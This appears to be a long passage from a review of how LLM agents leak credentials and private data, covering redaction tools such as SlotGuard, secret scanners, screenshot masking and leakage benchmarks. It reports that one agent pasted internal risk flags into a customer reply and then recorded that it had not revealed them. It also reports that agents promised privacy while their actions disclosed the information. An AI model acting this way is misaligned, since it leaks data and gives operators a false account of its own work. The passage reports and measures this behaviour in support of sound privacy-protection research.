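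Arunagiri and colleagues report that the model removed more than 95% of sensitive content. They wrote the test set themselves and do not say how many documents it contains, so the figure is hard to compare with others. They also asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to reconstruct the redacted words, and it recovered fewer than 10% of them. That test counts only exact matches, so a guess of "buying a supplier" for "acquiring Harwick" would probably get no credit, even though it reveals the secret.

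Neither this study nor RedacBench shows whether people would apply a policy consistently. In RedacBench, the two annotators discussed their disagreements until they reached consensus, but the paper does not report how often they initially disagreed. They also wrote the policies after identifying the sensitive facts, so the policies fit the texts unusually well. A company must write its policy before knowing what its employees will put in their emails. A direct test would give several people the same policy and the same new documents, and measure whether they agreed more than the participants in RedactionBench did.

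Some policies are worded so broadly that people could disagree about what they cover. One RedacBench policy treats "All strategic business, financial, operational, legal, and diplomatic information" as confidential. Almost every sentence in a company's email could fit that description, so a redactor that applied it literally would leave very little. The policy also restricts access to authorised people with a legitimate business need, but the redactor cannot apply that condition because its instructions contain only the policies and the text, not who will read the result.

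A clear policy can also be wrong. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu argue that laws and company policies are not the same as privacy norms, since a law may permit something that people regard as a violation, such as photographing a stranger on a train. Similarly, a company could write a precise rule that lets an agent read every message its staff send to HR, and the staff could reasonably object even if a redactor followed the rule perfectly.

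A workable rule for the acquisition memo would have to be much narrower than those in RedacBench. It might read, "Until we announce the deal, the purchasing agent may receive changes to orders, but nothing that suggests we are buying a supplier or cutting shifts." This rule specifies the recipient, its task, the secret and an end date. Two careful people applying it would probably redact the memo in similar ways, leaving little more than the instruction to stop ordering from the rival.

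But only someone who knows about the deal can write this rule, and the people who manage the company's redaction software probably don't know about it. The rule also discloses the secret more plainly than the memo does. If the redactor runs on a provider's servers, the provider receives the rule too, so a company that uses rules like this should run the redactor on its own machines.

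## Redacting an agent's files, commands and credentials

A coding agent's transcript grows as the agent works, whereas a clinic note or a memo is finished before a redactor reads it. The model replies to a task with a command. The agent software runs it, adds the output to the transcript and sends the whole transcript back to the model, which replies with the next command. After an hour, the transcript may contain hundreds of files, error messages and directory listings that no person has read, and any of them could contain a password.

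### How one key reaches the provider

Xia and Park (2026), in *SlotGuard*, describe a key they found in the logs of agent sessions. A debugging command had run `ps`, which lists the programs running on a computer, including the commands that started them. One line looked roughly like this, with an invented key:

```
AZURE_OPENAI_KEY="${AZURE_OPENAI_KEY:-q8Rt2LmX5vNc}" uv run python experiment.py
```

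The part in braces makes the computer use the stored key if there is one, and otherwise the key written after `:-`. Someone had typed a key there as a fallback. A scanner that only checks for a key directly after the equals sign would miss it.

The agent software adds the `ps` listing to the transcript, and the provider receives it with the next request. If the agent runs `ps` on turn 5 of a 40-turn session, each of the 35 remaining requests contains the key. The provider may keep these requests for 30 days, and the agent's own logs and traces hold more copies.

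Resending the transcript also gives an inconsistent redactor more chances to fail. Suppose a language model checks the whole transcript before every request and has a 95% chance of catching the key each time. If its misses are independent, it has an 83% chance (1 − 0.95³⁵) of missing the key at least once in 35 requests. It is safer to redact each piece of output once, before it joins the transcript, and to resend the redacted version.

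Secrets can also arrive in fragments. An agent that reads a long file in two parts may cut a token in half, so that one output ends with the first line below and the next begins with the second:

```
PAYMENTS_TOKEN=tok_9fK2mQ
x7LwB4rTz8Hd
```

A pattern for the full token matches neither half, but the provider receives both and can join them.

Many secrets get into transcripts through carelessly written software. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, examined 17,022 skills, packages of instructions and scripts that people install to extend an agent. They ran the suspicious ones with fake credentials and found 520 that exposed credentials, 83 of them malicious. In 394 of the 520, the script printed the credential and the agent software added it to the model's context. Developers often print such values while testing and forget to remove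 the print statement. Another common mistake, in 77 skills, was passing credentials in places such as command-line arguments, which a process listing can reveal.

Agents can also read secrets directly. Developers often keep keys in a `.env` file, and the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) warns that if the agent is allowed to read this file, its contents enter the tool output. The handbook describes telling the agent not to read secrets as "a preference, not enforcement".

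Some users paste credentials into an agent's session themselves. *Cybersecurity AI (CAI) Dataset* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026) found pasted credentials in 1,059 (0.46%) of 230,935 sessions from an agent framework for security testing. One GitHub token appeared 1,023 times across three sessions. The search covered only recognisable formats, such as OpenAI keys, so it would have missed ordinary passwords.

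### Where to put the redactor

A developer can build redaction into a single tool, into the agent software, or into a gateway that all requests to the provider pass through.

| | Tool | Agent software | Network gateway |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it can redact | Output from that tool | Prompts and output from every tool, before they join the transcript | Every request sent through it, from any agent |
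| The key in the process listing | Out of reach if only the file reader redacts | Within reach | Within reach |
| Where it can restore real values | Inside that tool | Just before a local command runs | In the model's reply |
| Main weakness | The agent can get the same secret through another tool | Each agent needs its own integration | It has little information about what the agent will do with a value |

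Xia and Park favour redacting in the agent software, because that software handles both the output going to the model and the commands coming back. They also recommend a gateway as a last line of defence. That seems sensible, since according to *Agent Authenticator* (2026), text that subverts an agent can also subvert safeguards running in the same process, which would include redaction inside the agent.

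Some gateways have to decrypt network traffic, so every computer that uses them must trust a new security certificate. *LLM-Redactor* (2026) avoids this by having users set the agent to send its requests to the redactor. The redactor keeps its list of placeholders in memory for only one request, so it has to rebuild the list from the resent transcript on the next. If the agent software has dropped some older turns to save space, the numbering could change, and [PERSON_1] could refer to a different person.

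A redaction product's name may not show which copy of the data it protects. Grafana's *PII and secrets redaction* describes two features of its monitoring service. The first removes secrets from traces before Grafana stores them, but it skips users' messages by default, and the model provider still receives the originals. The second, called guards, redacts requests before they reach the provider.

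Guards skip the model's recorded reasoning, because changing it would invalidate the signature the provider uses to check it. If a guard misses a key once and the model repeats it while reasoning, that copy will stay in every later request. Guards also permanently replace each match with the word "redact", so an agent can't use the original value in a command.

### SlotGuard

Xia and Park built SlotGuard, presented in July 2026, to keep redacted transcripts usable. It treats secrets differently from details that identify a person, organisation or computer, such as file paths, email addresses and server names.

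It replaces these revealing details with typed slots, which are placeholders that keep some of the original structure. For example, it turns the first path below into the second:

```
/Users/alice/acme/legal/layoff_bob.pdf
[REPO_ROOT_1]/legal/[SENSITIVE_DOC_1].pdf
```

The redacted path still shows that the file is a PDF in a folder called "legal", and the model can still request to open it. The numbers in this example are simplified. SlotGuard calculates each identifier from the value, its type and a secret key that changes every session, so nobody without the key can find the original by hashing every likely path.

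For secrets, SlotGuard generates a random fake with the same format, such as the same prefix, length and kinds of character. In the process listing, the line would keep its shape:

```
AZURE_OPENAI_KEY="${AZURE_OPENAI_KEY:-h3Wz9KpB7dJy}" uv run python experiment.py
```

Replacing a credential with a label such as API_KEY might lead the model to conclude that the key was missing, or make a web address invalid. Fake credentials are meant to keep commands working, whereas surrogates in clinical notes help to hide names that the redaction missed.

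SlotGuard keeps a table on the user's machine for the whole session that pairs each real value with its replacement. It also keeps a graph linking each protected value to its other forms, such as fragments, copies inside longer strings and later references. It finds these links with keywords and patterns, so it may miss a paraphrase.

When the model issues a command containing a slot, SlotGuard checks that the slot is in the table, has the right type and points to a permitted folder. It then inserts the real value and runs the command locally, without writing the restored credential back to the transcript. If the model generates a slot that isn't in the table, SlotGuard rejects it. *PromptGraph* (2026), a similar system for prompts, leaves altered or invented placeholders unresolved.

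All of this depends on finding the sensitive text. SlotGuard relies mainly on rules, including one for the fallback syntax in the process listing. An optional small language model on the same machine flags possible sensitive filenames and other names that the rules would miss. On 30 test filenames, adding the model raised recall from 40% to 100% but lowered precision somewhat. The model takes about 0.7 seconds, while the rules process a typical turn in 14 millionths of a second.

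#### What leaked

To test for leaks, Xia and Park generated 200 sessions and planted 852 credentials in them. Typed placeholders alone and format-preserving fakes alone each leaked 23.5% of the credentials, while the full system leaked none. The full system also removed all 20,814 sensitive characters that the researchers had marked in 9,229 file paths, and kept the file extension in 93.6% of the paths.

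The 23.5% figure is weak evidence of how often placeholders leak in ordinary use. It corresponds to 200 credentials, and the paper reports that both simpler methods leaked all 200 credentials that were split into fragments, so they caught everything else. If the researchers had split half of the credentials, the leak rate would presumably have been about 50%. The result is good evidence that redactors need to link fragments across a transcript, but nobody has measured how often keys arrive in fragments in real sessions.

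The zero also comes from artificial data. The researchers planted the secrets and designed the rules for finding them, and they say SlotGuard "does not guarantee detection of every sensitive value". They didn't compare it with commercial secret scanners or test whether a determined attacker could reconstruct the hidden values from the remaining text. In a separate set of 24 difficult inputs, SlotGuard handled 23 safely. The exception was the path to a file outside the permitted folders that normally holds an administrator's private login key.

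#### How placeholders break tasks

Xia and Park also gave four models 200 short tasks based on redacted transcripts. They compared SlotGuard to generic labels and to the placeholders used by VibeGuard, an open-source redactor. VibeGuard's placeholders combine a category with a string of seemingly random characters.

| Model | No redaction | Generic labels | VibeGuard-style placeholders | SlotGuard |
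|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 100% | 2.5% | 38.5% | 89.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 2.5% | 20.5% | 98% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 2.5% | 21.5% | 100% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.5% | 2.5% | 31.5% | 93.5% |

With generic labels, each model completed only five of the 200 tasks. If two files both become [PATH], the model can't specify which one to open, and the software can't determine which real path to restore. VibeGuard's placeholders distinguish the files but hide the folder names and extensions that would help the model choose between them.

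These tasks depend on exact paths and working commands, so they suit SlotGuard well. An agent summarising a support ticket could probably work with generic labels, because it only has to write sentences.

A second test used file names from TheAgentCompany, a set of simulated office tasks. It had 160 cases, made from 40 files in four folder arrangements each, and the models only had to choose the right file, not finish the original office task. They chose correctly in 87.5–95% of cases with SlotGuard, 90–95% without redaction, and none with generic labels.

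SlotGuard's fake credentials and the readable ends of its file paths both seem to matter. On 12 tasks with a small local model, the full system succeeded on ten, and removing either one reduced that to six. With so few tasks, the size of the drop is uncertain.

### How many keys secret scanners find

Software teams already use secret scanners, which search code for credentials, usually with patterns. Grafana based its redaction patterns on those of one scanner, Gitleaks. Tests on real code suggest that these scanners would miss many secrets in an agent's transcript.

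Gorijala (2026), in *Secrets That Survive Everything*, tested nine scanners on JavaScript that one organisation's websites sent to visitors' browsers. Claude Opus 4.7 and a human analyst had compiled a list of 194 credentials in it. The five scanners with the highest recall were:

| Scanner | Credentials found | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| SecretSifter | 151 | 78% | 86% |
| TruffleHog | 71 | 37% | 90% |
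| SecretFinder | 63 | 32% | 4% |
| JSluice | 62 | 32% | 41% |
| Titus | 40 | 21% | 78% |

The other four scanners each found 12 or fewer. TruffleHog, SecretFinder, JSluice and Titus used six extra rules written for the kinds of credential common on these sites. On a subset of 129 credentials, TruffleHog found 49.6% with the extra rules and 7% without them.

The organisation relied heavily on Microsoft's Azure cloud, which partly explains the low recall. Of the 194 credentials, 54 were Azure keys made of 32 letters and digits with no distinctive prefix, and 37 were encrypted, with the decryption key nearby. TruffleHog found none of these 91, but it found 69% of the rest. A company that mostly uses keys with distinctive prefixes could expect better results.

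SecretSifter's lead is harder to interpret because Gorijala developed the tool. A separate paper, *SecretSifter* (2026), acknowledges that some of its detection categories drew on knowledge of the credentials in this environment. Gorijala's figures also conflict. The breakdown by credential type adds up to 189 finds out of 194, but the overall total is 151. Gorijala attributes the gap to credentials with several labels, but the eight types add up to exactly 194, so no credential can have been counted twice. The conflict also casts doubt on the scanner comparison's main finding, that all nine scanners missed the same 27 credentials, although TruffleHog's numbers add up.

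SecretFinder's precision was low because it flagged 1,402 harmless strings, many of them fingerprints that identify a particular software build. If a redactor replaced these fingerprints with a generic label, an agent investigating a fault could no longer tell which version was running. *Argus* (2025) counted 370 false alarms from TruffleHog and 635 from Gitleaks in ten popular GitHub projects.

A language model can help sort real secrets from false alarms. In *Secret Breach Detection in Source Code with Large Language Models* (2025), a small model trained for this task had an F1 of 0.985 on 3,000 candidates. But pattern matching had selected all the candidates, so any keys it missed never reached the model.

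#### Keys missed because of the next character

A scanner may recognise a key in one place and miss the same key in another. Mishra (2026), in *Boundary-Mutation Testing for Pattern-Based Secret Detection*, generated keys and placed them in different kinds of code. Gitleaks recognised nine of the ten types of credential tested, but for six of those it missed every key followed by a comma, a closing bracket or an ampersand. In these invented lines, it would find a key of an affected type in the first but not in the other two:

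```
key = "KEY"
connect(KEY)
https://example.com/report?key=KEY&page=2
```

This happened because the scanner accepted only certain characters after a key, and its list left out several common ones. The test used version 8.21.2, so a later version may behave differently. A scanner that Mishra wrote missed some keys ending in a hyphen, a fault that would affect about one in 64 SendGrid email keys.

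TruffleHog had no trouble with punctuation but often needed supporting evidence to detect a secret. It did not detect an Amazon access key on its own, but did when the matching secret was in the same file. The two could be many turns apart in an agent's transcript, so a redactor that scans each output separately might miss both.

Mishra's scanner had the highest recall on the generated keys, but Mishra declined to rank the tools. Each tool either always or never detected a given type of key, so the 400 test keys amounted to only ten independent comparisons. None of the differences in recall was statistically significant.

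### Credentials in code written by agents

An agent can also copy a secret into the code it writes. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) compared agents' and people's pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) from between December 2024 and July 2025. Patterns for credentials written into the code matched 0.9% of the agents' pull requests and 2.2% of people's. Among the agents, the rate ranged from 0.5% for Cursor and OpenAI's Codex to 3.3% for Claude Code.

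The Claude Code figure comes from only 241 pull requests and represents about eight matches. Its pull requests were typically about eight times as large as the others, which gave the patterns more text to match. Kraishan didn't check whether the matches were real credentials.

GitGuardian, which sells secret detection, also found a high rate for Claude Code. It detected secrets in 3.2% of the public commits (saved code changes) that Claude Code co-authored in 2025, compared with 1.5% of all commits, according to SC Media's *AI coding assistants twice as likely to leak secrets* (2026). The headline's claim about AI assistants in general doesn't fit Kraishan's results, where agents as a group did better than people.

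A detected secret may no longer work. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) warns that vendors' counts of detected secrets depend on what their detectors cover and how they handle duplicates, and don't show that a credential was live. *Agent Authenticator* cites a survey that found 24,008 secrets in public configuration files for connecting agents to tools, of which 2,117 (9%) still worked.

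These figures all describe secrets that ended up in public code. A coding agent may send a key to its provider many times without writing it into a file, and public code can't show how often that happens.

### Screenshots

Agents that operate a computer through its screen take a screenshot after each action and send it to the model. A screenshot taken while an agent books a meeting room may also show an open email, a customer's name in a browser tab and a new message that has popped up. A redactor has to find the text in the image, decide which parts are sensitive and cover them completely, while leaving visible the buttons and fields that the agent needs.

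Beaumont (2026), in *ScreenLeak*, tested text and image redaction separately. The text came from window titles and other parts of the screen that software can read directly. The images were 190 artificial screenshots of apps such as Slack and Outlook, all containing sensitive details. The table shows how often each redactor missed nothing:

| Redactor | Pieces of text with nothing missed | Screenshots with nothing missed |
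|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91% | 4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 88% | 2% |
| Google Cloud DLP | 38% | 3% |
| Presidio | 35% | 0.5% |
| Small image detector | Not tested | 95% |

The large models were good at recognising sensitive text but poor at marking its position in an image. Newer versions may do better. The small detector has 28 million parameters and can run on a laptop. However, its training and test images came from the same program and used the same layouts and pool of names. Beaumont treats 95% as an upper bound and has not yet tested the detector on real screenshots.

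The scoring rule makes both results hard to interpret. A detail counted as found if the redactor's box and the correct box overlapped by at least 30%, measured as the area they share divided by the total area they cover. For a name 100 pixels wide and 20 high, a box over only the first 35 pixels scores 35% and counts as a success, though most of the name is still readable. A box 100 pixels wide and 80 high that covers the whole name scores 25% and counts as a miss. The small detector may have left some details partly visible, and the large models may have hidden more than their scores suggest.

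Masking too much can stop the agent from working. *GUIGuard-Bench* (2026) reports an experiment that applied masking to every screenshot an agent took while doing tasks on Android phones. The agent did better when it could see the private details a task required, but it still did worse than with no masking. The paper attributes much of the gap to detection errors, including boxes that covered content the agent needed.

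An agent needs to see the account number on a screen to pay a bill but not to change the font size. In *MaskClaw*, Zhao, Zheng and colleagues (2026) propose software on the user's own device that shows such a detail, masks it or asks the user, depending on the task and the recipient.

*CAPED* (2026) describes a way to keep masked screens usable. It covers private areas of the image with a solid block and replaces private text with numbered placeholders. If the agent tries to use a masked area, the software can ask the user to reveal it for that one action, and it masks the area again afterwards. If the provider receives a screenshot while the area is visible, masking it again doesn't remove the provider's copy.

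## What agents do with sensitive data that gets through

When a redactor misses a detail, the provider receives it with the next request, and the agent's logs and traces record it, whatever the agent does afterwards. Other people see it only if the agent repeats it in an answer, an email, a call to an outside tool or a note that a later session will read. The provider learns about the sale of Ines Moreau's veterinary practice as soon as the software firm sends her ticket to the model. Her staff could learn about it if the agent mentioned the sale in a reply to the practice's shared inbox.

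The number of details that reach the provider is the number present multiplied by the miss rate. For other people, there is one more factor:

details repeated to others = details present × miss rate × chance that the agent repeats a missed detail

Suppose an agent reads files containing 40 sensitive details in each session, and the redactor misses 5% of them. Two details per session then reach the provider. If the agent repeats one in ten of those to other people, then over 1,000 sessions the provider receives 2,000 details and other people receive 200.

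This works only if the last factor describes the details that the redactor missed. An agent's average over all sensitive details can be far too low, because a detail unusual enough to escape the redactor may also not strike the agent as private. In this invented case, the overall rates are still 5% and 10%:

| Details | Present | Redactor misses | Agent would repeat | Repeated to others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
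| Names, card numbers and similar | 36 | 0% | 3.3% | 0 |
| Unusual details | 4 | 50% | 70% | 1.4 |
| All | 40 | 5% | 10% | 1.4 |

Multiplying the overall rates gives 0.2, but the true figure is seven times as high.

Real agents show this pattern. *AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 agents on tasks involving email, calendars and documents. On average, they leaked 17% of credit card details and 29% of US Social Security numbers, but 77% of booking details and 85% of personal preferences. Card numbers are among the easiest data for a redactor to find, but neither Presidio nor Privacy Filter has a category for preferences.

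An agent may also withhold a secret that the redactor missed. For example, if a log splits an API key across two lines, the redactor may not detect it, but the agent may still recognise it as a key and leave it out of its email.

### The Singapore–Korea test

The AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea tested how agents handle sensitive data when nobody is attacking them. In June 2026, Baek, Noh and colleagues, in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, reported results for 12 routine tasks, such as welcoming new employees, processing refunds and booking flights. They looked for five kinds of failure:

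- mishandling data that is sensitive anywhere, such as a password;
- sending information to the wrong audience;
- breaking a written policy;
- retrieving or passing on more than the task needs;
- going into systems or records outside the task.

In one task, an agent had to arrange a meeting between two companies and send everyone a summary of the previous meeting. According to the notes, the agent's own company might sue the other for breach of contract. The agent had to remind its colleagues of this without telling the other company.

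The institutes tested three large models without naming them. A and B are closed, while anyone can download C. Each institute built its own test system and ran every model ten times on every task, for a total of 720 runs. A fourth model played the user and graded each run against a list of yes-or-no criteria. Pooling the published counts from both institutes gives these results, leaving out runs that could not be scored:

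| Model | Runs that met every safety criterion | Runs that met every safety and task criterion |
|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 18% |
| B | 79% | 40% |
| C | 45% | 22% |

Most failed runs broke only a few criteria. A run could fail for accessing data unnecessarily as well as for disclosing it, so the table does not show how often agents told someone a secret.

Agents could complete a task and still behave unsafely. In one task, a pushy customer with a delayed laptop order asked for the supplier's name and prices, which the agent was not allowed to reveal. In Singapore's runs, models A and C met all the task criteria but broke at least one safety criterion every time.

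The agents were generally careful with obvious secrets such as passwords. They did worse when a user pressed them or when the information was sensitive only in certain situations. Redaction would help least in the latter case, because information such as a supplier's prices or a possible lawsuit has no standard format.

One agent handling a refund noted in its reasoning that it must not tell the customer about the company's internal risk flags. It then pasted the flags, including a "critical" risk level, into its reply and recorded that it had not revealed them. A company that wants to know what its agents disclose therefore has to check the messages they sent, not the agents' own reports.

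The results also depended on the test system. On the six tasks that Singapore designed, model B met every criterion in 58% of runs on Singapore's system but 35% on Korea's. A company using the same model with different tools could get different results.

Human reviewers checked a tenth of the runs and agreed with the automated grader on 99.3% of criteria in Singapore's runs and 95.6% in Korea's. Most disagreements were about how to interpret a criterion. In one case, an agent that was supposed to summarise software issues and redact sensitive data read only the issues' titles. The automated grader marked the agent as safe because the agent never saw the sensitive data, but the human reviewer marked the criterion as not applicable because the run had not tested the agent's ability to redact. If a test counts such runs as safe, an agent that fails early can get a higher safety score.

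The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026) describes an earlier round with different models, in which graders disagreed more. People disputed 18% of the automated safety scores. The automated grader often counted reading sensitive data as a violation, even if the agent told nobody. That is a mistake in a test of what the agent tells other people, but the provider still receives everything the agent reads.

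### Whether more capable models leak more

LeadDev's *Frontier AI models haemorrhage sensitive data* (2026) reported that company agents had violation rates of up to 51%, and that "More capability means more leakage." Its source was *CI-Work*, a test by researchers at Huazhong University of Science and Technology and Microsoft. Most of the test's 125 simulated office tasks include four pieces of information the agent should pass on and four it should not. In a software renewal negotiation, for example, an agent correctly shared its company's usage figures but also revealed the company's contingency budget and a planned acquisition.

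A task counts as a violation if the agent's final message discloses at least one of the sensitive items. The table shows five of the nine models:

| Model | Tasks with a violation | Sensitive items disclosed | Needed items passed on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-3 | 51% | 27% | 95% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 43% | 22% | 88% |
| GPT-5 | 28% | 11% | 93% |
| GPT-4o | 21% | 9% | 87% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 16% | 6% | 53% |

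The 51% is therefore the worst model's result. DeepSeek-R1 had the fewest violations, but it also left out almost half of what the recipient needed. The true violation rates may be somewhat higher, because the automated judge missed some disclosures that human reviewers spotted and rarely made the opposite mistake.

LeadDev also reported that violations nearly doubled when users pointed GPT-5 towards specific sources. But in *CI-Work*'s example of such a request, the user also tells the agent to mention a possible delay to the recipient's promotion, so some of the increase may come from agents following instructions. Violations also rose when users only asked the agent to be thorough, and that increase is harder to explain this way.

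The claim about capability rests mainly on two findings. Larger versions of GPT-4.1 passed on more of the needed information than smaller ones but also leaked more. Across all nine models, those that passed on more needed information also tended to disclose more sensitive information, with a correlation of 0.40. That accounts for only 16% of the variation, and there are clear exceptions. For example, Qwen 2.5 32B disclosed about twice as many sensitive items as GPT-5 while passing on fewer of the needed ones.

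All nine models date from 2025 or earlier, and tests of newer ones contradict the headline. These are six of the 12 agents that Guo and colleagues tested on 936 tasks, with the software that ran each model in brackets:

| Agent | Tasks completed | Tasks with a leak, one run | Tasks with a leak in any of five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 (Claude Code) | 97.1% | 32.5% | 46.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenClaw) | 95.4% | 36.9% | 48.1% |
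| Claude Sonnet 5 (Claude Code) | 93.8% | 49.4% | 68.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google ADK) | 95.4% | 79.3% | 96.4% |
| Kimi K3 (OpenClaw) | 98.2% | 88.4% | 97.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google ADK) | 99.0% | 94.4% | 98.2% |

Two of the strongest models leaked the least. The software running the model also mattered, as Claude Opus 5 leaked in 43.6% of tasks when it ran in OpenClaw instead of Claude Code. The last column shows that one clean run is weak evidence that an agent will handle the same task safely again.

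These rates are much higher than a company should expect in ordinary use. Guo and colleagues reworded the requests to get agents to include too much, for example by asking for a source's exact wording. They then kept only the tasks on which another agent, running GPT-5.6 Sol, had leaked something, so the comparison between models is more informative than the percentages.

In *Capable but Careless*, Goel and Gurevych (2026) found a similar spread among 15 slightly older agents. Leaving out refusals, Claude Opus 4.7 leaked in 14% of scenarios and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 98%, though both completed most of their tasks. In two cases, a larger model leaked less often than a smaller one from the same company. GPT-5.4 leaked in 32% of the scenarios it attempted, compared with 65% for GPT-5.4-mini, and Claude Opus 4.7 leaked in 14%, compared with 55% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

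A weaker version of the claim may still hold. Across the 15 agents, those that completed more tasks tended to leak more, though the correlation of 0.49 narrowly missed statistical significance. Guo and colleagues' figures give a similar correlation of 0.44, though several of their 12 agents share a model. One likely reason is that an agent that copies everything it finds will include both what the recipient needs and what is private. Such copying reflects thoroughness more than capability, and the best recent models can complete tasks without it.

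Even those models make many mistakes. In *PrivacyAlign* (2026), GPT-5.5 had the lowest leak rate, 14.5% with an instruction to protect privacy. Only 71% of its responses avoided leaks and included everything the task required.

### Clinical answers that name nobody

An answer can describe only one patient even if it contains no name, date or record number. *MedPriv-Bench* (Guan, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that is helping to plan a patient's discharge from hospital and writes that the patient has untreated depression with suicidal thoughts, lives in a car with no fridge for injections, and refuses to discuss this with family. Someone who works at the hospital might know at once who this is. A more careful answer would recommend "proper medication storage" and a reliable support system without giving the reasons.

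To test how often models include such details, the researchers added invented facts to published case reports, covering the patients' mental health, stigmatised behaviour, social circumstances or distinguishing features. They wrote clinical questions that a model could answer better by using those facts. The nine models repeated at least one added fact in 70–98% of their answers when given no instruction about privacy, and in 55–93% when instructed to protect it.

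The instruction worked best on details that look like identifiers. With it, Claude Haiku 4.5 repeated 6% of the distinguishing features, down from 36%, but still repeated 61% of the mental health facts, down from 88%. Redaction similarly removes names and numbers but usually leaves the medical and social history that the assistant needs.

Limiting answer length was more effective. With a limit of 100 words, the share of GPT-5-nano's answers that repeated an added fact fell from 54.6% to 14.8%, while its usefulness score fell only from 4.88 to 4.53 out of 5. Giving the model less of the patient's record had a much smaller effect on leakage.

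These figures come from an automated judge that was often too strict. In a sample of 350 answers, it flagged leaks in 64%, while human reviewers found them in 47%. It was too lenient on GPT-5-nano's long answers, flagging leaks in 28% when reviewers found them in 41%. The word limit may therefore help more than reported.

Guan and colleagues counted an answer as a leak if it repeated even one added fact. They did not test whether anyone could identify a patient from the answers, and some of the added facts belong in a good answer. For example, a nurse arranging the discharge has to know that the patient has no fridge, and can probably read the full record. The risk arises when the nurse pastes the answer into a message to a transport company, or when the answer stays in a log that people outside the care team can read.

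### What filtering the output can add

An output filter checks what an agent is about to send, and removes sensitive details or blocks the message. It cannot keep those details from the model provider, which received them before the agent wrote the message. If an input redactor removes a detail, it keeps that detail from both the provider and everyone the agent writes to.

Output filters are still useful because some secrets have to be in the agent's context. In the meeting task, the agent needed the information about the possible lawsuit to remind its colleagues, so redacting it from the input would have spoiled the task. A check on the email to the other company could have stopped the leak if the filter could identify the recipients.

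An output filter can also check details that the redactor caught. If an agent writes [PHONE_1] in an email and the software restores the real number before sending the email, the recipient sees a number that the provider never saw. The software already has a list of these values, so it doesn't need to detect them again to check whether each one may go to that recipient.

A filter can catch details that the redactor missed only if it fails on different things. Two checks that use the same detector, each with a 5% miss rate, could let through nearly 5% of details, rather than the 0.25% expected if their misses were independent.

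Goel and Gurevych tested an output filter in which a separate model, Qwen 3.6 35B, redacted messages drafted by three agents. The model was not told what task each message was for. The share of scenarios with a leak fell from 37.7% to 10.2%, but the share in which the message included everything required also fell, from 63.3% to 22.5%.

Changing the agents' instructions gave a better balance. One version required the agent to list the recipient and what was appropriate to share before writing. Across the three sets of instructions, leaks fell to between 12.5% and 15.4% of scenarios, and the share of messages containing everything they should was 16 to 23 percentage points higher. The paper describes these instructions as strictly better than the filter, although the filter leaked slightly less. A filter that knew the task and the recipient might have removed less of what was needed. Similar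 instructions were less successful in *CI-Work*. They reduced GPT-5's violations only from 28% to 22%, and lowered the share of needed items passed on from 93% to 85%.

A filter also has to cover every channel through which data can leak. *AgentLeak* (2026) examined systems in which several agents work together and found leaks in 27% of final outputs, 47% of memory records and 69% of messages between agents. Checking only the final output would have missed 42% of the violations. Some leaks between agents may not have exposed data to anyone new, for example if both agents used the same provider and worked for the same employee. Leaks into memory are more worrying, because the agent may use the data later when working for someone else.

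Some disclosures contain no sensitive text to remove. *AgentTell* (2026) tested agents that learned something private on one website and then visited another. One agent noted that it would not share the user's subscription plan with the new site, then opened the site's guide for customers on the Plus plan. In 1,383 sessions, the agent wrote in its notes that it would keep the information private, but its choices revealed the information in 57% of those sessions.

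A secret can also influence what a model writes without appearing in it. In *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026), researchers gave models a secret, had them write stories, and asked other models to work out the secret from the text. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 87% on stories by a DeepSeek model, where guessing would score about 50%, but did no better than chance on stories by a GPT model. Stories leave much more room for this effect than a short business email does, because the writer can choose any subject.

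## Protections that do not depend on finding every secret

Redactors and output filters protect only the details they detect. An organisation can also give the agent less to read, or control who runs the model and what data they may keep. These measures protect an unusual abbreviation or an unannounced merger as well as they protect a phone number.

### Giving the agent less to read

Data minimisation means collecting, using and sharing only the information a task requires. For Ines Moreau's support ticket, the software firm could send the agent the fault description and the error log, and leave her contact details in its database. Keeping her phone number from the agent would then not depend on a redactor finding it. But the log still contains the API key, and she may have mentioned the sale in the description, so the firm would still have to redact those parts.

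Many prompts contain far more than the model needs. *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting* (2025) describes a search for the least revealing version of a prompt that still gets a useful answer. For GPT-5, the search could delete 85.7% of sensitive details and make another 8.6% vaguer, leaving 5.7% as written. For a very small model, 69.7% of the details had to stay as written. These figures are a best case, because the search can compare many versions of a prompt, while an organisation has to decide what to send before it sees any answer.

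Deciding in advance which data a task requires is harder with an agent, because the agent often discovers what it needs only as it works. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (2026) lists this as an open problem, along with working out which data a request in ordinary language covers. AirGapAgent, one system the paper describes, uses a separate program to select the user data that a task requires and withholds the rest from the agent. If the program withholds too much, the agent may have no sign that a relevant file exists and give a confident answer without it.

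An organisation can also minimise what the agent sends to outside tools. *ToolMinimize* (2026) describes software that removes, generalises or shortens fields in an agent's requests. It could replace "Memorial Sloan Kettering", a cancer hospital, with "medical appointment" before a calendar service receives the request. This hides the hospital's name from the calendar company, but the model's provider has already received it.

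### Planning without reading the files

*PLANTWIN* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, March 2026) presents a system that withholds all the files from the remote model. The model plans from an abstract description of them, and software on the user's machine carries out the plan. SlotGuard, by comparison, sends the model a redacted transcript.

In one of the paper's examples, a developer asks an agent to review the code that handles logins for security problems and compare it with the code that handles payments. The project also contains a file of live API keys and a history that names the developers. Local software prepares the description in four stages:

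1. It labels each file with its type, its role and what the agent can do with it.
2. It removes names, file paths, keys and other identifiers.
3. It replaces exact values with broad ones, so a file's size becomes "small", "medium" or "large".
4. It puts the result into a fixed form that has no room for free text.

In simplified form, the remote model might receive this:

```
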